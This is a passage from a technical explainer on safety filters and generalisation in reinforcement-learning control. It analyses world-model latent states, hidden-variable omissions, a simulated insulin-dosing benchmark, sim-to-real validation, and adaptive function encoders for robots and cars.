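The second diagnostic tests whether the world model can predict safety labels in advance. The model receives three steps of a recorded run, then predicts 16 steps ahead using only the actions the robot took, with no further images. The engineer compares the predicted safety labels with the recorded ones.

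In the wax task, the model with both cameras scored an F1 of 0.986 and the colour-only model scored 0.899. The colour-only model was right in 83% of cases, whereas always predicting "safe" would have been right in 90%, because only about 10% of the recorded outcomes were unsafe.

The colour-only model's false alarms explain why the filter left the pan on the hotplate. Both models missed about 2% of cases, predicting "safe" when the wax overheated, but the colour-only model also raised false alarms in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the other model. In one recorded run, the robot lifted the pan and the wax stayed safe, but the colour-only model predicted a violation. A fallback policy trained inside that model has little incentive to lift the pan.

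The overall scores for the rice task are almost identical, at 0.988 with the camera alone and 0.991 with the touch sensor. But in the cases where the two models disagreed, the camera-only model was right 25% of the time and the model with the touch sensor 75%. Most moments in a recording are probably easy to judge, because the bottle is upright or the rice is already on the plate, so a failure in the second before a spill has little effect on the average. The test with 50 filled bottles was more revealing because it included only actions that caused a spill.

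### Using a better sensor only in training

Thermal cameras may be too expensive to fit to every robot. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a third version of the world model that receives only colour images but predicts both colour and thermal images. The thermal images are needed only as targets during training, so the finished robot works without a thermal camera.

This cannot add temperature information to the colour images. The third model's normalised information was 0.15, no better than before, but its predictions improved, with an F1 of 0.943 over 16 steps. The experiment cannot show whether the latent state itself improved or only the predicted effects of actions did.

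The next table shows how the three filters behaved on the real robot. Kim and colleagues report the brightness of the thermal image when each filter intervened, so the temperatures in the table assume that brightness rises evenly with temperature over the camera's range of 57 to 77 °C. This assumption is consistent with their limit of 72 °C.

| World model | Pan lifted | Temperature at intervention |
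|---|---|---|
| Colour images only | 3 of 20 | 68.7 ± 6.1 °C |
| Colour and thermal images | 20 of 20 | 70.9 ± 1.5 °C |
| Colour images, thermal images predicted in training | 20 of 20 | 67.4 ± 4.2 °C |

When the filter had thermal images only during training, it learned how to intervene but not when. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier on average than the filter with a thermal camera, and at much more variable temperatures. That would often be too soon for a cook who needs the wax at 70 °C. The lift rate does not measure timing. Lifting the pan was the right response in every trial, so a filter that lifted it at the first sign of warmth would also have scored 20 out of 20.

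The same approach may be less useful for a prediction gap. A model could learn from touch data that full bottles spill when tilted, but its observations would still not show whether a particular bottle is full. For the rice task, Kim and colleagues instead kept the camera-only model and set its filter to reject actions at a much lower predicted risk.

A controller can also plan for the worst outcome that is plausible under its world model. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement can land the egg properly or flip it, depending on the egg's weight and the oil on the spatula, neither of which the robot observes. If the training data contain both results, the world model predicts a spread of next states. Their method searches for the most harmful transition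 close to this prediction, excluding latent states unlike any in the training data, and chooses actions that remain safe under that transition. On a real arm, it reduced the failure rate of a safety filter from 44% to 13%. However, the predicted spread can cover only the hidden conditions that varied during training.

### How many safe actions a latent state forces a filter to refuse

When a latent state omits a hazard, a filter can still avoid most accidents by refusing more actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a way to measure this conservatism from recorded data. They group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap of a latent state is the fraction of safe recorded actions that share a cell with an unsafe one.

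Suppose a log contains 100 cases of light braking at 40 m from the obstacle, 90 safe and 10 unsafe, and another 100 at 90 m, all safe. If the latent state includes only speed and distance, the cases at 40 m share a cell. A filter that makes one decision per cell can block the 10 unsafe actions only by also blocking the 90 safe ones, so the overlap is 90 of the 190 safe actions, or 47%. If the latent state also included grip, the 10 unsafe cases, which were on icy roads, would have their own cell and the overlap would be zero.

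The overlap is the lowest possible share of refusals for a filter of this kind that accepts none of the recorded hazards. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including all the safe actions in it, and it reaches the minimum if it refuses no other cells.

Mootz and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball towards a goal. In each episode, one extra block stands in a random place. The camera images show the block, but the readings of the ball's position and speed do not. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions.

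They compared three latent states. The first came from a world model trained without safety labels. The second came from the same model with label prediction added to its training, much as Safe SLAC adds a cost term. The third came from a separate, smaller encoder trained only on the safety labels and placed beside the unchanged world model. They trained a classifier for each latent state and set its threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

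They also created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs judged correctly | Accepted hazards involving the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model alone | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 0% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 10% | 12% | 32% |
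| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 86% | 3% | 72% |

The world model's encoder received images of the block, but its latent state omitted the block. The encoder learned by predicting its own next latent state, which an encoder can do well without recording everything in view. Adding safety labels to this training changed little. The separate encoder retained the block, and its filter refused about half as many safe actions. With this filter, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter, while collisions fell from 48% of episodes to 7%.

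All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, as intended. But the filter on the plain world model accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. Its overall rate stayed low because it rejected many unsafe actions near walls.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells for the latent state, it fell to about 0.85 for the plain world model and 0.37 for the separate encoder, although the ranking stayed the same. The trained classifiers were not restricted to these cells, so they refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing encoders than for predicting how a particular filter will behave. The experiment covered one maze and one world model, and each of the two world-model encoders was trained only once.

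A separate encoder helps determine whether the sensors missed the safety information or the world model discarded it, which the linear probe can't show. If the encoder can predict the labels from the same images, the images contained the information and the world model discarded it. If it can't, the engineer has reason to suspect the sensors, because no encoder can recover information that the images don't contain.

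### Hidden variables that leave no trace

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that an omission can make a latent filter useless without causing any detectable error. In their example, the system has two state variables, and the encoder keeps x₁ but drops x₂. With u as the control input, they change according to

dx₁/dt = u and dx₂/dt = b x₁ − a x₂

The system is safe while h = 1 − x₁ − k x₂ is zero or positive. Let a = −1 and k = 1, and suppose x₁ stays at 0 with no control input. If x₂ starts at 0, it remains there and h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows as 0.01eᵗ, and the system becomes unsafe after 4.6 seconds. The latent state and the control input are the same in both runs, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one.

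A natural way to monitor a world model does not detect this problem. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the next observation, and make the filter more cautious when the two differ. This can detect many modelling errors, but in the example above the model predicts x₁ perfectly, so the two states never differ and the filter never becomes more cautious.

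An omitted variable does less damage in three other cases. If a is positive, x₂ stays within limits as long as x₁ does, and a fixed safety margin can cover it. A fixed margin can also work if the harm from x₂ levels off as x₂ grows. If x₂ affects the motion of x₁, so that dx₁/dt = u + c x₂, the controller can calculate x₂ as (dx₁/dt − u)/c. Road grip affects motion in this way, but only during hard braking.

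Mootz and colleagues measure the required margin by the fibre defect D(z), the largest amount by which true safety can fall below a reference value among states with the same latent state. If a latent safety score φ(z) is no higher than the true safety h of the reference state, then every state x with that latent state satisfies

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

For the car at 20 m/s, the stopping distance is about 42 m longer on the slippery road than on the good one. With the good road as the reference, D(z) is about 42 m, and subtracting it means treating every road as slippery. Errors in the world model require a further margin. In tests with encoders trained on a simulated cart that balances a pole, the fibre defect indicated which encoders had a useful safety bound, but the size of the world model's errors did not. Calculating the defect requires the true state, which is available in a simulator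 but usually not from camera recordings.

### Labels from the same camera

A check based on safety labels is only as good as the labels. In the wax task, the labels came from a thermal camera. If people had instead labelled the colour images by eye, the labels would have depended on those images alone. The normalised information could then be close to 1 and the predictions accurate, even while the wax exceeded 72 °C. Training the latent state to predict those labels would not help, because it would learn only whether the wax looks overheated.

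Outcomes can partly replace a missing sensor. If a car brakes fully from the same speed and distance but sometimes stops and sometimes crashes, something outside the observations affects the result, perhaps chance or a hidden variable. Repeated measurements within a trip help separate the two, since a car that needs 68 m for every full stop on one trip and 25 m for every stop on another is probably on different surfaces. But this requires records of hard braking, and there may be only a few records of outcomes that cannot safely be repeated.

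The recordings must also include different values of the hidden variable. Kim and colleagues could fill a bottle or leave it empty, but they acknowledge that finding such gaps is harder in less controlled settings. If every recorded road was dry, a car at 20 m/s could stop whenever the obstacle was more than 25 m away. Speed and distance would then determine safety exactly, and the probe, the predictions and the overlap could all look perfect. On an icy road, the same estimator would wrongly classify every distance between 25 m and 68 m as enough to stop.

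## Testing a policy on dynamics it was not trained on

Recordings made on dry roads cannot show how a controller will behave on ice. To find out, an engineer can run the finished policy in environments whose dynamics differ from those in training and measure how much safety it loses. This loss is the safety generalisation gap:

gap(ξ) = C_ξ(π) − C_train(π)

where C_ξ(π) is the expected cost of policy π under hidden parameters ξ, and C_train(π) is its expected cost in training. A small gap alone does not make a policy safe, because a policy that crashes equally often everywhere has no gap at all.

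### Choosing the test environments

The test should vary quantities that the controller cannot observe but that affect which actions are safe. For a car, these include grip, load and the delay before the brakes respond. The test should use new values of each quantity, some inside the training range and some outside it. Jeen and colleagues tested both kinds of value by altering the mass and damping of robots.

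Tests beyond the training range show where a policy stops being safe. For example, a car that approaches at 20 m/s and brakes fully from 40 m can stop wherever the friction coefficient is at least 0.51. An engineer can compare this threshold with the friction on the roads where the car will drive, which is harder to do with an average crash rate over an arbitrary set of roads.

Changing one quantity at a time shows which one causes a failure, but it can miss failures that occur only when two quantities change together. The table gives this car's stopping distance when the obstacle is 40 m ahead.

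| Grip | Brakes respond at once | Brakes respond after 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25 m | 31 m |
| 0.55 | 37 m | 43 m |

The car fails when both changes are made together, but not when either is made alone. Testing every combination soon requires too many runs, since five quantities with four values each give 1,024 environments. Varying each quantity alone and then combining the values that came closest to causing a failure requires fewer.

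### Reporting more than the mean

The engineer needs the result for each environment, especially the worst one, because the mean crash rate can be low even when the policy almost always crashes on one road.

When an engineer tests a policy in many environments, the worst crash rate observed is partly due to chance. If the policy has a true crash rate of 5% in each of 20 environments and the engineer runs it 20 times in each, there is a 79% chance of observing a rate of 15% or more in at least one environment. Fresh runs in the environment with the worst result show whether it is really worse than the others.

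A policy that completes ten test runs without a crash could still have a true crash rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a crash in each environment.

A policy can crash more often in a test environment because the dynamics are unfamiliar or because the environment is harder. Training a reference policy in each test environment separates the two effects. For example, if a policy trained on a very slippery road crashes there in 8% of runs, and a policy trained on other roads crashes there in 10%, unfamiliarity accounts for only two percentage points.

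### A benchmark with simulated diabetes patients

Kwon and colleagues measured the safety generalisation gap in a blood glucose simulator. In type 1 diabetes the body makes no insulin, and in type 2 it responds weakly to insulin. Every five minutes, the controller can recommend a meal or a bolus (a single dose of insulin). It receives 14 numbers, including the glucose reading and its trend, the insulin still active from earlier boluses, and the time and size of the next planned meal. It does not observe how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how fast the patient absorbs and clears it.

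The simulator has 30 virtual patients, of whom ten are children, ten are adolescents and ten are adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. For each of the nine combinations of age group, diabetes type and pump use, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on one patient and tested it on the other nine in that age group. They trained each policy for 5 million steps, or about 17,000 simulated days, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

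The experiments used eight constrained algorithms, three of which weigh cost against reward with a Lagrange multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian combines the multiplier with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. TRPO-Lagrangian uses trust region policy optimisation, which instead limits the overall difference between the old and new policies. Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) subtracts the weighted cost from the reward and trains on the result.

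The other five build the cost limit into the update in different ways:

- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) estimates how a small change would affect reward and cost, then takes the best step that should meet the limit.
- Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) takes a step towards higher reward, then moves to the nearest policy that should meet the limit.
- Constrained update projection (CUP) also improves the policy first and corrects it by projection afterwards.
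- First-order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS) works out the best constrained change to the action probabilities, then fits the neural network to it using only first derivatives.
- CRPO alternates, raising reward while the cost is acceptable and reducing cost when it is not.

### The loss of safety on new patients

The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The study also uses a risk index that averages 10·f(G)² over time, where G is the glucose level and

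f(G) = 1.509 × ( (ln G)^1.084 − 5.381 )

The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises faster below that level than above it. A reading of 54 mg/dL, which counts as severely low, adds as much risk as a reading of 232 mg/dL. The table gives the results without any safety filter.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
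|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

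Under CPO, the new patients spent about two and a half more hours a day outside the healthy range than the training patients did. Kwon and colleagues use two safety targets, a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the new ones. PCPO never learned to control even its training patients, so its results could not get much worse on the new ones.

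### How much of the gap comes from the new patients

Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes seven. According to the appendix, the results on the training patients also come from seven-day episodes, so the gap between training and new patients most likely does not reflect a difference in episode length. The conference slides by Kwon and colleagues list new patients and longer episodes as two separate tests, but the study gives no time in range for one-day episodes. The effect of longer episodes is therefore unknown, and any harm they do is already included in the figures for the training patients.

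The size of the gap is uncertain because the table and the appendix disagree. PPO-Lagrangian's time in range on new patients is 75.2% in the table, but 78.7%, 80.1% and 77.6% for the three diabetes types in the appendix. All three figures are above 75.2%, so they cannot average to it. If the appendix figures are used for all seven competent algorithms, with equal weight for each diabetes type, the mean gap shrinks from 10.4 points to about 8.

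The first patient in each group may also be easier to treat than the other nine. Kwon and colleagues did not train reference policies on the test patients, so they cannot tell whether a policy did worse because a patient was harder to treat or because the policy had not been trained on that patient. The patients differ in many respects at once, as real patients do, so we cannot tell whether insulin sensitivity, absorption or something else caused the losses. We also cannot tell from the published averages over patients whether most new patients did slightly worse or a few did very badly.

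Training on a single patient is a severe test. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients is scarce, although few patients could supply the 17,000 days of data used in training. They did not test whether training on several varied patients would close the gap. The training constraint set a limit of 100 per one-day episode on a cost designed for the simulator. The table reports clinical measures instead, so it shows worse glucose control on new patients but not how often the policies exceeded the cost limit.

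### A glucose predictor fitted to each patient

Kwon and colleagues added a safety filter that forecasts the patient's glucose, to recover some of the lost safety without retraining. Its predictor, called BA-NODE (basis-adaptive neural ordinary differential equation), encodes recent glucose readings, insulin and meals into a latent state. Several learned differential equations then generate different curves of possible glucose changes over the next two hours. The predictor adds a weighted sum of these curves to the latest reading to produce the forecast.

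The weights adapt the forecast to the patient. The method applies the same curve generator to stretches of the patient's past data and finds the weights w that best reproduce what happened:

w* = argmin over w: ‖Gw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

G contains the generated curves, y contains the observed changes in glucose, and the term with λ keeps the weights small. This calculation replaces retraining. It is based on function encoders, which represent an unknown function as a weighted sum of learned functions. The filter needs some history before it can forecast, so it uses only fixed rules at the start of treatment.

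In the main test, the predictor's average error over two hours was 2.8 mg/dL, compared with 3.2 for an ordinary neural differential equation and 4.1 for a transformer. Kwon and colleagues trained the predictors on 15 days of simulated data and tested them on another five days. They do not state that the test patients were different, so the predictor may have trained on the same patients.

Another test in the appendix, on what the paper calls an unseen test set, gives much larger errors, from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30.0 mg/dL for children with type 1. The paper does not explain the difference. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced these errors by only 1% to 10% compared with using fixed weights for each diabetes type. This may understate the benefit of fitting, because the fixed weights were averages over the same test patients.

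### How the filter changes the recommendations

The filter takes the policy's most probable boluses, pairs each with every possible meal size and forecasts the resulting glucose. It penalises a combination if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold somewhat below 180. If glucose is already below 60, it strongly favours a snack of fast-acting carbohydrates and discourages insulin.

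The penalties are finite. If M(a) is the adjustment for action a, the filtered policy is

π_filtered(a) ∝ π(a) · exp( M(a) )

Actions that the filter classifies as unsafe receive a penalty, M, of −5, −10 or −15. Kwon and colleagues chose the value for each algorithm using validation data. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous bolus a probability of 95% and a safe alternative 5%. The dangerous bolus still has a probability of 11% with a penalty of −5, but only about 0.1% with −10.

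The table shows how the filter changed time in range. The last column gives the change in glucose variability, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a positive number means less stable glucose.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump | Variability, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
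| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

The gains of about 14 points highlighted in the abstract occur in only one of the three diabetes types, where time in range reached 95% with CPO and 93% with PPO-Lagrangian. PCPO stayed below 46% in all three types, because the filter can only change the probabilities of actions that the policy already proposes. CUP also controlled type 1 diabetes poorly, and the filter did not improve its results there.

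Without a pump, three algorithms made glucose less stable even though time in range rose. Kwon and colleagues attribute the instability to rescue snacks, which raise glucose suddenly. The event rates fit that explanation. For PPO-Lagrangian, the rate of low-glucose events fell from 17.4% to 9.4%, while that of high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

Averages also hide a serious failure in one training run. For CPO without a pump, the filter reduced the mean rate of low-glucose events from 16.5% to 9.7%, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 16.6 percentage points. That is possible only if one run had a rate of about 29%, well above the unfiltered mean, and the other two were close to zero.

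A simpler filter with fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps, usually did worse overall than the predictive filter. It forces a snack below 70 mg/dL, blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a correction dose above 250 unless much insulin is still active. In type 1 patients treated by PPO-Lagrangian, it reduced low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%. With the predictive filter, low-glucose events were 4.0% and high-glucose events 2.4%. But with CPO, the fixed rules left fewer low-glucose events than the predictive filter, 1.8% against 5.5%. The better choice could therefore depend on how much worse a clinician considers low glucose than high.

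The main results assume that patients follow every recommendation the simulator accepts. In a further test, simulated patients followed 100%, 75% or 50% of them. CPO's gain from the filter, averaged over the diabetes types, stayed between 3.5 and 4.2 points, while CRPO's fell from 9.2 points at full compliance to 2.9 at 50%. These figures are probably optimistic, because Kwon and colleagues reported results for the penalty strength that gave the best time in range in this same test. Even so, CPO's gain of 3.5 points at full compliance is less than half the average of 7.8 in the table above.

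The filter's forecasts also made the simulations 33 to 41 times slower on ordinary processors. That may be acceptable for a policy that decides every five minutes, but one that drives a car must decide in a fraction of a second.

### What the glucose theorem covers

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee against low glucose. It assumes that, for any action, the forecast overestimates glucose by more than ε at some point in the forecast period with probability at most α:

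P( max over τ of [ forecast(τ) − true(τ) ] ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α

If the filter allows an action only when the forecast stays above 70 + ε, an allowed action keeps the true glucose at or above 70 mg/dL with probability at least 1 − α. The threshold of 80 sets ε to 10 mg/dL, which was chosen as roughly twice the predictor's root-mean-square error of 4.4, but the corresponding α was not measured. In the appendix test with the larger errors, the average error exceeds 10 mg/dL in five of the nine patient groups. The theorem concerns only overestimates, but α could be large with errors of that size.

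The filter they built also departs from the theorem's conditions. It switches off the forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small amounts of noise there made it recommend rescue snacks repeatedly. At a reading of 78, the policy can therefore recommend a small bolus even if the forecast would show glucose falling to 60. A fixed rule still discourages larger boluses between 70 and 180, and the simulator blocks any bolus when glucose is below 70. But the theorem does not apply between 60 and 80, where a mistake would lead to low glucose soonest.

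The theorem covers only allowed actions, but because the penalties are finite, the filter can still choose an action that failed the check, as in the example with the 11% probability. The filter also checks only the most probable boluses. Suppose every checked bolus is unsafe and an unchecked one has a probability of 0.1%. A penalty of −5 on the checked boluses raises the unchecked one's probability to 13%, although nobody has forecast its effect. To match the theorem, the filter would have to forbid every action that failed the check or was not checked, and use a safe fallback policy when none passed.

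Even with a strict filter, the theorem's 1 − α guarantee limits how often the filter allows a harmful action, not the share of allowed actions that are harmful. If a bolus would certainly cause low glucose in a particular patient, a filter with α at 1% allows it at most 1% of the time, but it causes harm every time it is allowed. The guarantee also applies to each decision separately, and a seven-day episode contains 2,016 decisions.

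### Why simulated tests can miss failures on real robots

The same diabetes simulator produced both the training and test patients, so the benchmark cannot detect an error that all the simulated patients share. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong, and that real use would require clinical validation.

In robot experiments by As and colleagues, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met their cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on real hardware. More tests in the same simulator could not have ruled out this failure. The hardware results are uncertain too, since each policy had only a few trials.

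Part of the explanation is that small errors in the dynamics accumulate. In full, the bound that As and colleagues place on the real cost is

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + ( γL / (1 − γ) ) · D

where C_sim is the average simulated cost and D is the average distance between the simulated and real outcomes of a single step. L measures how sharply the expected future cost can change between nearby states. At γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so a simulator can be accurate to within a small error at each step and still leave a large possible difference in total cost.

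In their work on the four-legged robot, the simulated models' predictions of the next state differed most when the robot stumbled or flipped over. This suggests that an engineer with time for only a few hardware trials could look for failures by concentrating on manoeuvres where the predictions differ.

Zubia et al., in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, say that earlier work on safe transfer assumed the safety-relevant dynamics would stay the same in the new environment. Their method first makes the agent robust in a controlled environment, then guarantees safe transfer under what they call a mild assumption. They report that their policies remained safe when the dynamics changed.

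### Testing a new policy without running it

Testing an unsafe policy on hardware can cause the harm the test is meant to detect. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid this when a safe controller is already in operation. Their method, Dejavu, uses the old controller's real runs to estimate the new policy's cost before the new policy takes any action.

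It does so by reweighting the recorded costs. If the old controller π chose action a in state s, and the new policy π̃ would choose it with a different probability, the step has the weight

ρ(s,a) = π̃(a|s) / π(a|s)

Multiplying the weights up to time t gives ρ₀:ₜ, and the new policy's expected cost is

J_c(π̃) = E_π[ Σ γᵗ ρ₀:ₜ c_t ]

Suppose the old controller brakes hard in 500 of 1,000 runs and lightly in the other 500. It crashes in 10 of the hard-braking runs and 50 of the light-braking runs, a crash rate of 6%. The new policy would brake hard 90% of the time, so each crash after hard braking is weighted by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each crash after light braking by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The new policy's estimated crash rate is therefore (10 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2)/1,000 = 2.8%.

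The calculation uses no model of the road, so an inaccurate simulator cannot make the estimate wrong. At worst, the simulator produces new policies that fail the test or need more data to pass. The estimate also remains valid when neither controller observes the grip, because the recorded outcomes already reflect the real roads. If the old controller observed the grip but the log did not record it, the weights would be wrong for the same reason that driving logs become confounded.

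An estimate from limited data needs a margin, and an engineer who checks the result after every batch will eventually see a lucky one. Dejavu handles repeated checks with a method that resembles a series of bets. It starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the average cost is m. After a run with cost Y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the capital changes to

K_new = K_old × ( 1 + λ(m − Y) )

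where λ is the size of the bet. If the true average really is m, the capital does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The engineer can therefore stop as soon as it does. With m = 0.1, λ = 1 and α = 0.05, each run without cost multiplies the capital by 1.1, so 32 such runs in a row are enough to reach 20. A run with the maximum cost divides the capital by ten, and it takes another 25 runs without cost to recover.

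The new policy has to resemble the old one, because the weights multiply. Ten steps with a weight of 1.8 each give a combined weight of 357, so a few unusual runs would dominate the estimate. Dejavu assumes a known maximum weight and scales the costs by it. If the weights can reach 10, the effective limit in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the number of runs needed rises from 32 to about 300. Setting the maximum too low would bias the estimated cost downwards, making the policy look safer than it is. The engineer can detect this by checking whether the average weight falls below 1, the value it should have.

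Dejavu divides a fixed lifetime risk among the tests for a series of updates. The simplest version divides a total of 5% into 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second, 0.42% for the third and so on, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. The full method reuses data after a policy fails and carries unused risk forward after one succeeds. Tangri and Calliess report that experiments on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators support their theory.

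The guarantee covers only the average cost in the conditions where the old controller collected its data, so it can hold even if the controller being tested crashes in a rare condition. If the data come from summer, the test provides no evidence about winter, and the controller has to detect the change while driving.

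## Estimating the hidden dynamics during operation

A car that can detect ice while driving does not have to treat every road as icy. Adaptive controllers try to detect such conditions by estimating the hidden parameter from recent transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the next state. The policy π(a|s,ẑ) and the safety estimator Q_C(s,a,ẑ) then take the estimate ẑ as an extra input.

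Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove that a controller can lose reward when it has no input that distinguishes between environments. Suppose action a₁ is better than a₂ by δ in one environment and worse by δ in another, and the controller cannot tell the two apart. If it picks a₁ with probability p, it loses (1 − p)δ on average in the first environment and pδ in the second. At least one of these losses is δ/2 or more, however much data the controller has trained on. For the same reason, the controller can choose an unsafe action when the safe action differs between environments.

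### Function encoders

Suppose a controller pushes a frictionless cart of unknown mass with forces of 1 N and 2 N, and measures accelerations of 0.52 and 0.97 m/s². Acceleration is proportional to force, a = wF, and the weight w is 1 divided by the mass. Least squares picks the w with the smallest total squared error:

w = Σ F a / Σ F² = (1 × 0.52 + 2 × 0.97) / (1² + 2²) = 0.492

The mass is therefore about 2.03 kg, and the controller can predict the effect of a 5 N push it has never tried. If it had applied no force, both sums would be zero and every mass would fit the data equally well.

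Weak pushes also give imprecise estimates. If each acceleration reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s², the standard error of w is 0.03/√(ΣF²). Pushes of 1 and 2 N then give a mass range of about 1.98 to 2.09 kg. With pushes of 0.1 and 0.2 N, the range around the same estimate would be about 1.6 to 2.8 kg.

Few robots have a formula as simple as a = wF. A function encoder learns several curves from data instead, and represents any particular dynamics as a weighted sum of them:

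f(x) = c₁g₁(x) + c₂g₂(x) + … + c_k g_k(x)

*Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu, 2025) trains the curves g, which are neural networks, on several datasets, each recorded under one setting of the hidden parameters. For each dataset, least squares finds the best weights c, and gradient descent then adjusts the curves to reduce the remaining error. After training, the curves stay fixed and only the weights change, as in the same team's earlier work on robot dynamics, *Zero-Shot Transfer of Neural ODEs* (2024). The glucose predictor fitted to each patient also used this method.

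How accurately the encoder estimates new dynamics depends on how they relate to those in training. In one demonstration, Ingebrand and colleagues trained on quadratic functions with coefficients between −3 and 3. The encoder also reproduced quadratics with coefficients as large as 20, because these are still weighted sums of the training functions. When the data came from a cubic, an encoder with three curves returned the closest quadratic, while one with 100 curves came reasonably close to the cubic because it could use the curves not needed for quadratics.

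They also predicted the movements of a simulated four-legged robot. The training robots had limb lengths and motor strengths 0.5 to 1 times normal, and the test robots had 1.5 to 2 times normal. The function encoder gave the best stable predictions on these larger robots, although a transformer and an autoencoder were nearly as good. The experiment measured prediction error and did not test safety.

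When a hidden parameter lies between two training values, the dynamics may not be an average of the dynamics at those values. Suppose the brakes deliver the deceleration the driver asks for, up to a limit of 2.9 m/s² on a slippery road and 7.8 m/s² on a good one. A 60:40 mix of these two responses gives the right limit for a grip of 0.5, which is 4.9 m/s². But if the driver asks for 4 m/s², the mix predicts about 3.4 m/s², while the real car would deliver 4 m/s². The training data should therefore include roads between the extremes. In their work on adaptive shielding, Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the training data poorly cover extreme dynamics.

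### Updating the weights at every step

Solving for the weights once is not enough for a robot that drives from pavement onto ice. Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025), in *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time*, update them after every transition:

c_new = c_old + K ( y − ŷ )

Here y is the observed change in the robot's state and ŷ is the change the old weights predicted. The gain K determines how far one observation moves the weights, and it shrinks as uncertainty about them falls. A forgetting factor makes older observations count for less. This method, recursive least squares, takes the same amount of computation at every step.

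Ward and colleagues tested the method in a simulator on surfaces ranging from high-friction pavement to ice. Starting with all weights at zero, a model with eight curves predicted motion on ice well after about five seconds, or 50 transitions. A model without adaptation kept making large errors. In an example run through an obstacle course that turned icy, a robot using the method finished, while one using gradient-based adaptation hit obstacles.

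The test on a real robot gave weaker evidence. A small wheeled robot drove around cardboard boxes at an ice rink, crossing between ice and a patch of turf. The adaptive model made more accurate predictions than the other models, but the planner kept control of the robot whichever model it used. Ward and colleagues expect adaptation to matter more at higher speeds.

The starting weights also matter for safety. With all weights at zero, the model predicts that nothing will change, so it would predict that a car 40 m from an obstacle stays 40 m away. A safety filter that relied on this model would allow almost any action in the first moments. Starting from the weights for the most slippery surface in training would be safer.

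### History encoders and privileged parameters

Other adaptive methods differ mainly in what changes during operation.

| Method | What changes during operation | What training requires |
|---|---|---|
| Function encoder | The weights of fixed curves | Data grouped by hidden parameter |
| History encoder | A code computed from recent transitions | Usually the true hidden parameters, from a simulator |
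| In-context learning | The history that the policy receives | Experience of many tasks |
| Safe meta-learning | The parameters of the neural network | Experience of many tasks |

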